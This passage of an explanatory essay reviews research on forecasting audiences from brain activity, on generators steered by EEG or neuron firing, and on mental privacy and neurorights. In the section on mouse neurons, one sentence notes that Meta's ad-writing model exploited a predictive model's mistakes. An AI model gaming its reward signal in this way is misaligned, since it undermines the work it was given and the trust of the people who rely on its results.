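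Tests on posed faces can make emotion recognition look easier than it is. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, argue that researchers have relied on such faces and confused three questions: which faces people make when they feel something, how accurately others read those feelings, and how others respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. Software that identifies a posed scowl has recognised a scowl but not necessarily anger, because the person posing may not have been angry. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, found that even posed expressions vary. Actors given a situation to imagine did not simply produce the standard face for each emotion.

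### Forecasting an audience from a few brains

The best evidence that bodily signals are informative comes from studies in which a small group's brain activity forecast what a much larger group would do. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned the brains of 30 people as they looked at 36 appeals for documentary films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. After seeing a picture and a description, each person chose whether to fund the film. The researchers gave each person $5 and carried out one of their choices for real. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their funding targets.

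The researchers focused on a few brain regions, above all the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that becomes active when people anticipate something good. A model using activity in these regions correctly classified 59.1 per cent of the funding outcomes. A model using the group's own choices and ratings correctly classified 52.9 per cent, which was not significantly better than chance. In a replication with 32 people and new appeals, the figures were 61.1 and 55.8 per cent.

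Brain activity was much less useful for predicting what the people in the scanner would choose. Their ratings predicted their own choices with 86.4 per cent accuracy, while activity in the brain regions did so with only 57.8 per cent. Genevsky and colleagues explain this by dividing a choice into stages. People first react emotionally, in similar ways, and then weigh up considerations that differ from person to person, such as risk. The final choice reflects both stages, but activity in the nucleus accumbens mainly reflects the first, so it is less useful for predicting that person's choices and more useful for predicting other people's.

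The accuracy figures are modest, and simpler methods might match them. In the first study, 83 per cent of appeals with a picture of a face succeeded, compared with 50 per cent of those showing text and 17 per cent of those showing a place. Using these differences to predict outcomes would have classified about 26 of the 36 appeals correctly, or 72 per cent, without a scanner. That method relies on hindsight, though, and activity in the nucleus accumbens still carried information about the outcomes after the researchers allowed for the type of picture. In the replication, 22 of the 36 appeals failed, so always predicting failure would also have been right 61.1 per cent of the time. The researchers' direct comparisons are better evidence, because the brain model fitted the outcomes significantly better than the behavioural model in both studies.

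Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, applied the method to YouTube. They analysed scans of 36 people watching 32 videos from the Discovery and Animal Planet channels. Participants had to watch at least the first four seconds of each video, and could soon afterwards skip the rest. The researchers then compared activity during those first four seconds with two YouTube statistics:

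| Share of variation explained by… | Views per day | Share of the video watched |
|---|---|---|
| the group's choices or viewing times | none | 35% |
| the group's ratings of their feelings | about none | none |
| brain activity | 28% | 16% |
| all three together | 23% | 51% |

The percentages are adjusted for the number of measures in each model, so adding measures can lower them. Only brain activity helped to forecast how many people would start a video. The group's behaviour was a better guide to how long people would keep watching, though adding brain activity improved the forecast. Videos got more views when activity was high in the nucleus accumbens and low in the anterior insula, a region linked to anxiety and other arousal. Blinking helped to predict how long an individual would watch but did not forecast the YouTube figures.

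With only 32 videos, 28 per cent is an uncertain estimate. When Tong and colleagues tested the model on videos not used to fit it, its typical error for views per day was 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the choices and 0.85 for the ratings. The YouTube statistics were also older than the scans, so the study did not test forecasts of future viewing. Few participants recognised any of the videos, and excluding those who did gave similar results.

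Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested whether earlier brain scans could forecast the choices of new online samples of 2,956 people for crowdfunding and 992 for videos. A model combining activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, a region linked to the later weighing up, explained 25 per cent of the variation in how often the online participants chose each item for crowdfunding and 22 per cent for videos. Only the nucleus accumbens made a statistically significant contribution. The scanned group's own choices explained 10 per cent for crowdfunding and 0.5 per cent for videos, neither statistically significant. For crowdfunding, those choices did forecast the choices of the online participants who most resembled the scanned group in age, sex and other characteristics. The brain forecast worked about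 as well for participants who differed from the scanned group as for those who resembled it. Scanning 20 to 25 people seemed to be enough.

That result makes it less likely that the earlier findings were flukes, but it is not an independent replication because it reused brain data from the same laboratory. The online samples also represented the real markets poorly. Their preferences correlated at only 0.12 with the original Kickstarter results and 0.24 with the YouTube ones.

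Christin Scholz and colleagues' *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* draws on a larger body of evidence, pooling raw data from 16 fMRI datasets that cover 572 people and 739 messages. The findings fit the theory that messages work when the brain responds to them as rewarding or socially relevant, though the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* reports differences between contexts.

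The evidence is weaker for devices that people could wear at home. Guixeres, Bigné and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Neuroscience-Based Metrics Predict Recall, Liking and Viewing Rates in Online Advertising*, measured the brain responses, heart-rate variability and gaze of 35 people and found a correlation with YouTube views. But they used only eight Super Bowl commercials, so one unusually popular advert could account for much of the correlation. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* lists EEG studies that forecast the success of videos, television programmes and film trailers. It adds that fMRI remains the most popular method because it can detect activity deep in the brain, where the nucleus accumbens lies.

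Brain forecasts would be most useful to a platform before it released a video, when it had no clicks to learn from.

### Replacing the sensor with a model

A proxy model is used to predict a person's response instead of measuring it. Advertisers can already buy predictions of gaze. Developers typically record where people look in many pictures, then train a model to predict where they will look in a new one. The model's predictions are shown as a heatmap, with bright patches over the parts of an advert likely to attract the eye.

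*Bannerflow now scores ads for attention before any budget is spent* (Rijo, 2026) describes one such product, announced in October by Bannerflow, a Swedish advertising software company. The product offers attention heatmaps and a "clarity" score, and recommends changes to distracting parts of an advert. The announcement did not say how the company trained the model, whether it used eye-tracking data, or how well the predictions matched real results. Rijo says that companies selling attention measurements usually publish at least some validation. Even an accurate heatmap would show only where people look, so an advertiser would need separate evidence that adverts with better heatmaps sell more.

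Meta has built a model called TRIBE that predicts the fMRI activity a video will produce across a viewer's brain. It uses existing AI models to turn the video's pictures, sounds and words into lists of numbers, then combines these to make its prediction. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which won a competition to predict people's brain responses to films. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) reports that the model's predictions for unfamiliar material had an average correlation of 0.215 with the measured responses, compared with 0.210 for the runner-up.

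The second version, TRIBE v2, draws on over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained it on 25 of them and tested it on the other 695. On the dataset with the clearest recordings, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical participant's scan. A single scan contains a lot of noise and individual variation, so the model can estimate the average response better than one person's scan can.

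TRIBE v2 also reproduced classic findings, such as the location of the brain area that responds to faces. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) separately tested which inputs the predicted regions respond to most strongly, and the results matched what neuroscientists already knew. These tests show that the model has learned something about how brains process pictures and sounds. But its developers note that it treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model behaviour, so it can't directly predict whether someone will keep watching.

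Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether its predictions would be useful for that anyway. They ran the competition-winning model on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and compared its output with YouTube's "most replayed" graphs, which show the moments viewers return to. For each second, they reduced the predicted brain response to one number:

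Strength = √((P₁² + P₂² + … + Pₙ²) / n)

P₁ to Pₙ are the predicted responses at n points on the brain's surface, where n is 20,484. With only two points and responses of 3 and −4, the strength would be √(25 / 2), or about 3.5. Squaring makes a drop in activity count as much as a rise.

Viewers often replay the beginning of a video, so any measure that starts high and then falls will seem to predict replays. After Sahu and Pandey removed such trends, the correlation between predicted brain responses and replays was 0.058, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack had a similar correlation with replays, at 0.040. Looking at particular brain regions did not help, and the predicted responses did not show which videos had more views or likes.

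Sahu and Pandey trained another model to convert the full pattern of predicted brain activity into a replay graph, but it did no better than the average replay graph of the other videos, which uses no brain data. Both reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos the model had not seen. With a stricter correction for trends, the model's correlation fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched the graphs of unrelated videos just as well. A company that skipped these checks could have presented the first result as proof that simulated brain activity predicts engagement.

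Sahu and Pandey suggest that training on many people's scans teaches a model the typical response and removes the differences that might predict behaviour. The version they used also covered only the brain's surface, so it left out the nucleus accumbens, the region whose activity in real scans was used to make successful forecasts. TRIBE v2 includes deeper regions but predicts their activity two to three times less accurately than the surface's. Sahu and Pandey tested only videos that were already popular, and people may replay a moment because they missed a word. Their results also don't rule out a correlation below about 0.14.

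A proxy model also has no information about the viewer, so unless someone adds data about Marta, it makes the same prediction for a video whether she is alert, bored or asleep. d'Ascoli and colleagues improved TRIBE v2's predictions for individuals by training it further on each person's fMRI recordings, but this required up to an hour of scanning per person.

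## Can bodily signals steer what is generated?

Meta trained its ad-writing model on clicks, but a similar system could use a bodily signal instead. It would generate something, measure the body's response and make more of whatever scored well. The most convincing demonstrations come from animals, because researchers can record the activity of single cells in an animal's brain.

### Images evolved for one neuron

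*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used the firing of monkeys' neurons to guide an image generator, which turned a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment started with 40 grey textures. While a monkey looked at a fixed point, a screen showed each picture for a tenth of a second, and an electrode recorded the response of one neuron or a small cluster. The software kept the ten lists that had produced the most firing and made 30 new ones by mixing numbers from successful lists and altering some at random. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

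The response to generated images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, and average increases ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across monkeys. The researchers had mixed in a fixed set of ordinary pictures, and the response to those stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more active over time. The pictures generated for one neuron developed into a brown object topped by a smaller pinkish shape with dark spots. When the researchers later tested that neuron on 2,550 photographs, five of the ten that produced the strongest responses showed a monkey's head and torso.

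The same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo designed images with an artificial neural network that predicted how monkeys' neurons would respond. Some of the images activated a chosen neuron more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic pictures did. Others strongly activated one neuron while the other recorded neurons responded little.

Walker and Sinz (2019) took a similar approach with mice. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice as the animals saw 5,000 photographs, then trained a neural network overnight to predict the responses. For 150 neurons in each mouse, they used the network to create the image predicted to excite that neuron most, and they showed these images to the same mice over the following days. Of the 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to their image than to one from a simpler model. The difference was statistically significant for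 228 of them, while ten neurons responded significantly more to the simpler model's image. Testing the images on real neurons mattered because a generator can exploit a predictive model's mistakes, as Meta's ad writer did.

A neuron's response to a shape is very different from a feeling or a decision to buy, and few people would accept an implant to watch advertisements. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used a model that predicts responses in the human visual system. Their software generated 100 images in each of 1,000 categories, picked the categories with the best predicted responses, and refined images within them. Volunteers' brain responses shifted when they saw images chosen or generated this way. But the software designed the images beforehand, so a viewer's reaction could not change the next picture.

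### Faces generated from EEG

EEG can detect when someone notices a thing they are looking for, though it cannot isolate a single neuron. The voltage over the back of the head rises about a third of a second after the thing appears, a response known as the P300. In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (2020), Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo used the P300 to generate faces. They believed theirs was the first study to adapt a generative model with brain activity.

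Thirty people watched artificial faces appear at a rate of two per second. In each of eight tasks, they concentrated on faces with one feature, such as blond hair or a smile. Software trained on each person's EEG then estimated which faces matched. The model that generated the faces represented each one as a list of 512 numbers, so the researchers averaged the lists for the faces flagged as matches and generated a new face from the average.

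Averaging works because the flagged faces share the relevant feature and differ in everything else. Suppose each face were described by a list of only two numbers, one for smiling and one for hair colour, and the software flagged (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, −0.4) and (0.7, 0.1). The average is (0.7, 0), a smiling face with mid-range hair colour. A few wrongly flagged faces would weaken the smile without removing it.

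One to three months later, the participants returned to judge the EEG-guided faces, mixed with faces that the same process had generated from shuffled feedback. Neither they nor the laboratory assistant knew which were which. The participants picked the EEG-guided faces as matching the category 90 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for the shuffled-feedback faces and 2.5 per cent for faces generated from images that the software had classed as non-matches.

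This is good evidence that EEG can steer a generator, but the participants knew what to look for and could have supplied the same information by pressing a button. The generator was also too slow to run live, so the software produced the new faces from EEG recordings.

Later work by the same group targeted personal taste. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, 30 volunteers looked at artificial portraits and paid attention to the ones they found attractive, and the researchers used the volunteers' EEG to generate faces to suit each person. Spapé compared the task to swiping on Tinder, except that the volunteers only had to look. An advertiser would find this more useful than detecting blond hair, because no one has to define the target beforehand. But the volunteers were deliberately sorting faces, and someone scrolling idly might produce a much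 weaker signal.

### How MindPilot works

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, describe a system that searches for an image that will produce a chosen brain response. Its objective is:

u* = arg max sim(f(g(u)), y)

Here u is an image and g(u) is the EEG response to it, which may come from a person or a proxy model. The function f reduces that response to a list of features, and y is the list for the target response. "Sim" measures how similar the two lists are, and "arg max" means that the system looks for the image whose list is most similar to the target's.

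The similarity score measures how closely the patterns of the two lists match, regardless of their overall size. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where each 5 is the overall size of a list, √(3² + 4²). Identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

MindPilot's search starts with ten random pictures. The system obtains a brain response to each picture and uses it to calculate the picture's score. To decide what to change next, it uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which estimates the score of an untried picture from the scores of similar ones. It relies on estimates because nobody can calculate how a small change to a picture would affect a brain's response, as software can for the output of an artificial neural network.

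Suppose a picture of a dog scored 0.62, one of a fox 0.66 and one of a kettle 0.41. The Gaussian process would predict a higher score for a picture between the dog and the fox than for one between the dog and the kettle. It also estimates which small change to a picture's list of numbers would raise the score fastest. An image generator turns the adjusted list into a new picture. MindPilot also mixes the lists of successful pictures, much as Ponce and colleagues did, and adds some fresh ones so that the search doesn't get stuck. It then scores the new pictures and repeats the cycle.

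### Simulated brains, real EEG and ratings

Li and colleagues ran most of this optimisation on proxy models and then tried two tasks with ten people. The evidence differs greatly between the three:

| Experiment | What guided the images | Result | Comparison without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | EEG predicted by a proxy model | similarity to the target image of 0.71 | 0.57 with random guidance |
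| Matching a memorised image | live EEG | people rated later images as more similar | none described |
| Finding pleasant images | people's ratings | average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 | none described |

The proxy models learned from recordings of ten other people, who had each seen thousands of pictures. The best model's predictions correlated with the real EEG at 0.34. This is fairly close to the highest correlation that noise would allow, conservatively estimated at 0.39.

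The simulation has the strongest control condition, random guidance. The generated images were less like the target with random guidance, so the predicted EEG must have contained useful information. But MindPilot was trying to raise the similarity between brain responses, which was only 0.546 with EEG guidance and 0.524 without it. Simulated EEG is also easier to work with than real EEG. In a separate test, software identified pictures much more accurately when it was trained and tested on simulated signals than when either the training or the test signals were real.

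In the live EEG task, each person memorised a picture for a minute, then saw a series of images for five seconds each and rated how similar each was to the picture. The system had chosen the picture and used a corresponding brain response as its target, so it did not have to guess what the person was thinking of. The EEG determined which images came next, and the ratings served only to check the results.

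Li and colleagues report that the ratings rose over ten rounds and that the EEG-based scores correlated with them. They excluded four of the ten participants from the correlations because of poor recordings, but documented no threshold for what counted as poor. The software also skipped the slower methods of removing eye and muscle signals, so some of the useful information may have come from those signals rather than from the brain.

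The study had no comparison group, so the rise in ratings could have other causes. People's memory of the target may have faded, which would make more pictures seem similar to it, or they may have expected the system to improve. To test this, the researchers could have run the same task with EEG from another session. The correlations suggest that the signal contained some information about perceived similarity, at least in six people, but they don't show that feedback from the EEG made the images better.

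In the third task, the system chose or generated new pictures using people's ratings of earlier ones, not EEG, much as a feed shows more of what a user has liked. People rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 for sad or unpleasant to 1 for happy. The average rating could rise from 0.45 to 0.60 without any lasting change in mood. If people rate pleasant pictures at 0.75 and unpleasant ones at 0.15, an equal mix averages 0.45 and a mix with three quarters pleasant pictures averages 0.60, even if nobody's reaction to any picture changes.

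Researchers in related fields use the kind of control that the live tasks lacked. *Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) describes a training system for people who might one day see through a visual implant. Participants search a virtual desk shown as a ten-by-ten grid of dots. Between attempts, they receive either feedback based on their own EEG or sham feedback that looks the same but does not depend on it. This comparison can show whether any benefit comes from the EEG.

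That system calculates an "engagement index" by dividing the strength of faster brain rhythms (beta) by the combined strength of two slower ones (alpha and theta). If beta is 6, alpha is 8 and theta is 4, the index is 6 / (8 + 4) = 0.5. This differs from the engagement that platforms measure, and a high index would not show that someone wanted to keep watching.

### Frightening pictures

*Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience* (Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2024) compared skin conductance with people's own fear ratings as a guide for generating images. Twenty people viewed AI-generated animals and rated their fear on a ten-point scale while a sensor measured their skin conductance. After every eight pictures, software mixed the highest-scoring ones to make the next eight, for ten rounds. It selected pictures in three ways: by fear ratings, by skin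 conductance or by random scores.

By the last three rounds, the pictures selected by ratings were 1.67 points more frightening than those selected at random. The pictures selected by skin conductance differed from the random ones by only 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The skin signal still seems to have contained some information. Selecting pictures by skin conductance mostly led to insects, as selecting by ratings did, whereas random selection tended to lead to mammals. Valevicius and colleagues think the insects selected by skin conductance lacked whatever makes a picture consciously frightening. Bodily arousal and the feeling of fear may depend partly on different brain processes. Alternatively, the sensor may have been too noisy to distinguish mildly unpleasant insects from terrifying ones in 80 pictures.

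When the software could alter all 768 numbers that described a picture, it failed to settle on any kind of image, so the researchers had to restrict it to 80 dimensions that covered animals. A company trying to optimise every aspect of a video would have far more to search through.

This work is meant to study how the brain produces fear. Valevicius and colleagues next propose to use live brain scans to evolve pictures that activate particular regions, then ask people whether they find the pictures frightening. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes a related method that uses software to generate images that raise the predicted activity of the amygdala, a region long associated with fear. Such images might eventually help in treatment, for example by letting a therapist adjust how frightening a spider looks, but the fear experiment did not treat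 anyone.

### Films and poems altered by EEG

Artists have built systems that respond to EEG live. *Real-Time Neuro-Augmented Cinema via Generative AI* (Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues, 2024) describes one that changes the look of an existing film. It measures how varied the viewer's EEG has been over the past three seconds by testing how far software can compress the signal. More varied signals compress less. For example, 01010101 can be shortened to "01 four times", but 01101000 has no such shortcut.

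Before the film starts, someone writes two text prompts that suit it and express contrasting emotional states. The system alters the picture using the first prompt when the signal is less varied than the viewer's own baseline, and the second when it is more varied. The film plays unchanged at the baseline, and larger differences from it have a stronger effect. To avoid the long wait for generated video, the system uses a fast image model to redraw existing frames.

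*Bio-Mechanical Poet*, by Thölke, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, turns EEG into images, music and verse. The software finds the strongest frequencies in the signal and matches them to colours, planets' atmospheres and the light given off by chemical elements. A language model then writes a poem and an image prompt about the matches, which change every 20 to 40 seconds. The researchers chose these links for their artistic possibilities, so a match with phosphorus doesn't mean the person was thinking about phosphorus.

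Neither system optimises anything the way a feed does. A change in the EEG changes the picture, but the software has no target response and doesn't learn which pictures bring the viewer closer to one. Adding a target would be simple in principle. The film system could keep whichever prompt raised the signal's variety, though it is uncertain how that variety relates to enjoyment. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues say the measure matched subjective experience well during testing, but they report no study of its effect on viewers.

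### Advertisements and conversation

Advertisers tried a simpler loop in public in 2015. Bauer Media Outdoor (2015) describes a London poster campaign by the agency M&C Saatchi in which a camera registered whether passers-by looked happy, sad or neutral. Software treated the wording, layout, font and image as "genes" and tested different combinations, much as Ponce and colleagues did with the numbers used to generate their pictures. *M&C Saatchi Outdoor Advertising Personalisation* (Joseph, 2015) reports that a design counted as successful when people looked at it.

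This field trial tested advertising that adapted to gaze and facial expression, and it sensibly pooled many people's reactions. But the posters advertised an invented coffee brand called Bahio, according to McStay (2015) in *Now advertising billboards can read your emotions ... and that's just the start*. Nobody could buy the coffee, so the trial could not show whether a poster that attracted more looks or smiles would sell more. The trial is also too old to be much of a guide to what advertisers do now.

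Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models*, proposes a chatbot that would use EEG and eye tracking to sort a user's attention into five states, including distraction and mental overload, and adapt its replies. If Marta stopped concentrating halfway through an explanation of spokes, the chatbot might shorten the next part. This is a research plan, not a tested product. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) addresses an earlier step, detecting mental effort and agreement from EEG while someone talks to an AI.

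A persuasive chatbot could use a signal of agreement to tell which arguments were working before the person replied. Even with such a signal, it would be unclear whether adapting to it changed more minds. The experiments on faces, memorised pictures and fear do not help to answer this, because they measured how people judged images, not whether they changed their attitudes or bought anything.

### Noise, differences and delay

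The P300 shows how weak these signals are. Kangassalo and colleagues found an average difference of 2.36 millionths of a volt between faces that matched the task and faces that did not. Averaging n responses divides random noise by √n. If the noise in one response were 10 millionths of a volt (an invented figure), averaging about 18 responses would reduce it to the size of the signal. Researchers can show the same picture repeatedly, and the recordings used for MindPilot's proxy models include test pictures that each person saw 80 times. Someone watching a video at home usually sees it once, and a second viewing would produce a different reaction.

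Implants provide a clearer signal, but searches that use them still need a lot of data. The longest searches by Ponce and colleagues involved about 10,000 showings, at 40 pictures a round. A person who swipes every 15 seconds would need almost 42 hours to see that many videos.

Differences between people add to the problem. Kangassalo and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each participant, using data from a session of about an hour. MindPilot's developers say it does not explicitly allow for such differences. They also note that different pictures can produce similar EEG responses, so a system could reach its target response with a picture that means something quite different to the viewer.

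Delay matters less for a still image than for a video, but MindPilot's closed loop still took about 43 seconds to try ten samples in a benchmark that used simulated EEG. A viewer could swipe past nearly three videos in that time. The film system responds much faster because it reduces the brain signal to one number and chooses between two prompts.

### What a signal adds to clicks

Even a fast and accurate bodily signal would be of little use to a platform if clicks and watch time already contained the same information. The fear experiment gives some reason to expect this, because a simple rating steered the pictures well and skin conductance did not. Watch time is also free to collect and closer to what a platform sells.

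In Tong and colleagues' study of YouTube videos, adding brain activity to viewing times improved forecasts of how much of each video a wider audience watched. But the forecasts were for whole audiences, based on data from people lying in a scanner, and nobody used them to change a video while it was playing.

Bodily signals are probably most useful when the viewer gives no other feedback. A person watching a film in a cinema may not press a button for two hours. Sensors add less on a short-video app, where the viewer already gives feedback by swiping several times a minute.

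A company could test this by randomly dividing people wearing the same sensor into three groups. All three groups would see videos that adapt to their clicks and watch time. The second group's videos would also adapt to the viewer's own bodily signals, and the third group's to signals recorded from somebody else. The third group is needed because unpredictable changes might hold attention on their own. If the second group bought more or watched for longer than both of the others, the viewer's own signals must have helped.

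Such a test would need many more participants than a laboratory study of ten people, which would have almost no chance of detecting a 1 per cent gain from EEG. Even a gain that small would be valuable to a large platform. Kuaishou gained about as much from generated video and its new reward training.

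## Is it wrong to read a viewer's body?

Some critics object to recording viewers' bodily signals at all, whatever a company does with the recordings afterwards. A company could find in a test that these signals are no more useful than clicks, and still hold recordings of thousands of people's heartbeats and glances. Marta's headset, for example, recorded her glances at the red repair stand. If the company stores that record, or works out from it what she wants, it has learned something about her even if it never shows her an advert.

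### Signals people can't withhold

The main objection is that people give off these signals involuntarily. People control much of what others know about them by choosing what to say and do. Marta can decide not to click on a video, but she can't stop her pupils widening. A sensor that measures her pupils therefore takes information she did not choose to give, and the choice of what to reveal is a large part of what privacy protects.

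In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), the bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno describe privacy as an ability as well as a right. Competent adults filter information before they release it, for instance when deciding who gets their phone number, and they do this by thinking. They argue that a brain sensor bypasses this filter because it records the activity of the organ that does the filtering. It may also record signals that the person is unaware of producing.

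In *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep*, Heller (2020), a human rights lawyer, applies a similar argument to virtual reality. Heller calls pupil dilation an "involuntary like button", a phrase from an article by Avi Bar-Zeev, and worries that people will try to censor their feelings to keep companies from profiting from them. Many would fail, because reactions like pupil dilation are not under conscious control.

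Some signals are more involuntary than others, however. People can look away from a screen, although *Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* (2022) notes that they don't fully control their eyes. They have much less control over their pupils or sweat glands. People don't always mean to disclose anything through their clicks and viewing times either. When Marta replays the end of a clip, she wants to see the wheel again, not to tell the company anything. But if she learned that the app was counting replays, she could stop replaying clips, whereas if she learned that the headset was measuring her pupils, she would have to take it off to prevent that.

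### Blushing and being watched

Nobody thinks a friend does wrong by noticing a blush or a shaking voice. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, points out that people have always guessed at one another's states of mind from behaviour and from physical signs such as sweating. Reading other people and hiding one's own feelings are important social skills. Noticing what someone reveals involuntarily therefore doesn't always wrong them, and the objection to sensors needs a reason beyond the fact that the disclosure is involuntary.

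Reading a viewer's body may be wrong because sensors detect more than people can. Mecacci and Haselager (2017), in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, distinguish mental states that show, such as nervousness in someone with trembling hands, from those that an ordinary observer can't detect. A friend can see a blush but not a small change in skin conductance. *The Autonomous Mind*, an article on freedom of thought, argues that the ability to read other people evolved alongside the ability to conceal things from them. People seem to be better at concealing than at reading, since adults detect children's lies only slightly more often than chance. Sensors could change this, because people have no practised way to hide from them.

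Being read by a sensor also differs from being read by a friend. Marta can see that her friend has noticed her blush and can explain that the room is hot, and the friend will soon forget it. The headset gives no sign of what it has detected and may keep a record linked to her account. It also operates in her home, and Chandler notes that the law protects private spaces partly because people need a refuge from being observed.

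Suppose a doctor on a bus notices a tremor in a stranger's hand that suggests Parkinson's disease. The doctor does nothing wrong by noticing, but it would be wrong to find out the stranger's name and sell the information to an insurer, even though the tremor is just as involuntary in both cases. Sensing is more intrusive when the signal is involuntary, but much of the wrong lies in keeping, combining and passing on the information, as it does with clicks.

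### The case for mental privacy

Ienca and Andorno proposed a human right to mental privacy, which in general is a person's claim to control what others learn about their thoughts and feelings. Their version covers brain information that a device records, including signals outside conscious control. They consider it a relative right, which other interests can sometimes outweigh. For example, a court might order a brain scan of someone reasonably suspected of planning a serious crime. They contrast this with Paul Root Wolpe's view that the skull should be "a domain of absolute privacy".

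They treated pulse and skin conductivity, which lie detectors measure, as cruder and less direct evidence about the mind, so their proposed right leaves out most of the sensors in consumer devices. To close this gap, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, use the term "cognitive biometric data" for brain recordings and any other bodily measurements that someone could use to infer a mental state, such as gaze or heart rate. They argue that the risk to a person depends on what others can infer, whichever part of the body the signal comes from.

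Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, defends cognitive liberty, a right to self-determination over one's own mind. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026) distinguishes cognitive liberty, which mainly protects people from interference with their thinking, from mental privacy, which protects them from exposure. A company that secretly records someone's reactions but never acts on them would violate their mental privacy without necessarily violating their cognitive liberty.

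Heller introduces the idea of biometric psychography, which combines a bodily reaction with a record of what caused it to find out what a person likes. Traditional biometrics, such as fingerprints, establish who someone is. If Marta's pupils widen at 8.14 in the evening, that reveals very little by itself. Knowing that she was looking at a red repair stand at the time reveals slightly more, and hundreds of such pairs might show whether she is interested in repair stands or in red things. A virtual reality headset can record both her reaction and what she was looking at, because it tracks her eyes and draws the scene.

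Heller overestimates what some of the sensors can detect, for example by describing seven emotions as highly correlated with particular facial movements. Research on faces and feelings doesn't support that claim. But biometric psychography relies on patterns across many reactions, so it could work even if each reading were unreliable.

Ienca divides mental privacy into a narrow and a broad kind. The narrow kind concerns what someone is thinking or feeling now. Ienca compares violating it to reading a private diary, which is wrong even if the reader never uses the contents. The broad kind concerns statistical inferences about traits and risks, such as a tendency to depression, made without decoding any particular thought. The harm there comes from a profile that others can use to set prices, exclude people or discriminate against them. Working out that Marta wants a repair stand would affect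 the narrow kind, while predicting from a year of her eye movements that she will become ill would affect the broad kind.

### Is a new right needed?

Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, agrees that mental privacy matters but denies that it needs a right of its own. *Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz 2022) responds to the Neurorights Initiative's campaign for five new human rights, and argues that the general right to privacy already covers the mind. In 1890, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote that the common law ordinarily lets people decide how far to communicate their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". Anyone who wants a separate right must therefore explain why privacy of the mind differs in principle from privacy of the bedroom.

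Bublitz also asks what makes brain data special compared with search logs, location histories, or bank and health records. Someone's search for "early signs of Parkinson's" may reveal more than a headset could. A defender of the new right could reply that people choose what to type, whereas they can't control what a headset records. But they can't control what a blood test shows either, and existing health data rules cover that. This lack of control is a good reason to protect bodily data strongly, but it doesn't show that brain data need a separate right.

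Creating new rights also has drawbacks. Human rights limit what elected lawmakers can decide, and Bublitz fears that adding too many will devalue the existing ones. *Brain Data in Context* (2024) warns that stressing what is distinctive about brain privacy could undermine efforts to strengthen privacy law in general. *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* (2023) proposes relying on data protection law instead of new rights.

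According to *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*, existing European human rights law does not forbid all brain reading of criminal suspects without their consent. But a relative right like the one Ienca and Andorno propose would also allow exceptions.

Both sides of the argument over new rights think it is wrong to secretly read people's thoughts and desires, and they disagree mainly about which legal tool should prevent it. Magee and colleagues would add cognitive biometrics to the categories of sensitive data that existing laws protect, and Bublitz accepts a similar addition to European law for any brain data it doesn't already cover. In UOC's interview *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, Bublitz calls for a ban on revealing people's thoughts without their consent. One of his examples is a game that monitors players'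 brain activity and secretly tests their reactions to things such as red cars. The results could reveal desires the players don't fully understand.

### What a headset user can agree to

Consent seems to answer the objection that people did not choose to disclose anything, but only if they understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse it.

Understanding is difficult because bodily signals contain more information than most products need. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023) reports that eye movements can reveal gender, sexual preferences, body mass index and health, though most of the evidence comes from studies outside virtual reality. Heller lists autism, schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and concussion among the conditions researchers have linked to eye movements. In a German experiment that Heller describes, performance in a virtual maze correlated with risk of Alzheimer's disease.

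These findings don't mean that a headset can diagnose anyone. But someone who agrees to play a maze game would hardly expect to disclose a risk of dementia, and they may not know about the risk, in which case they can't decide whether to reveal it. Ienca and Andorno point out that international declarations on genetics recognise a right not to know one's genetic information, and headset data could raise the same problem.

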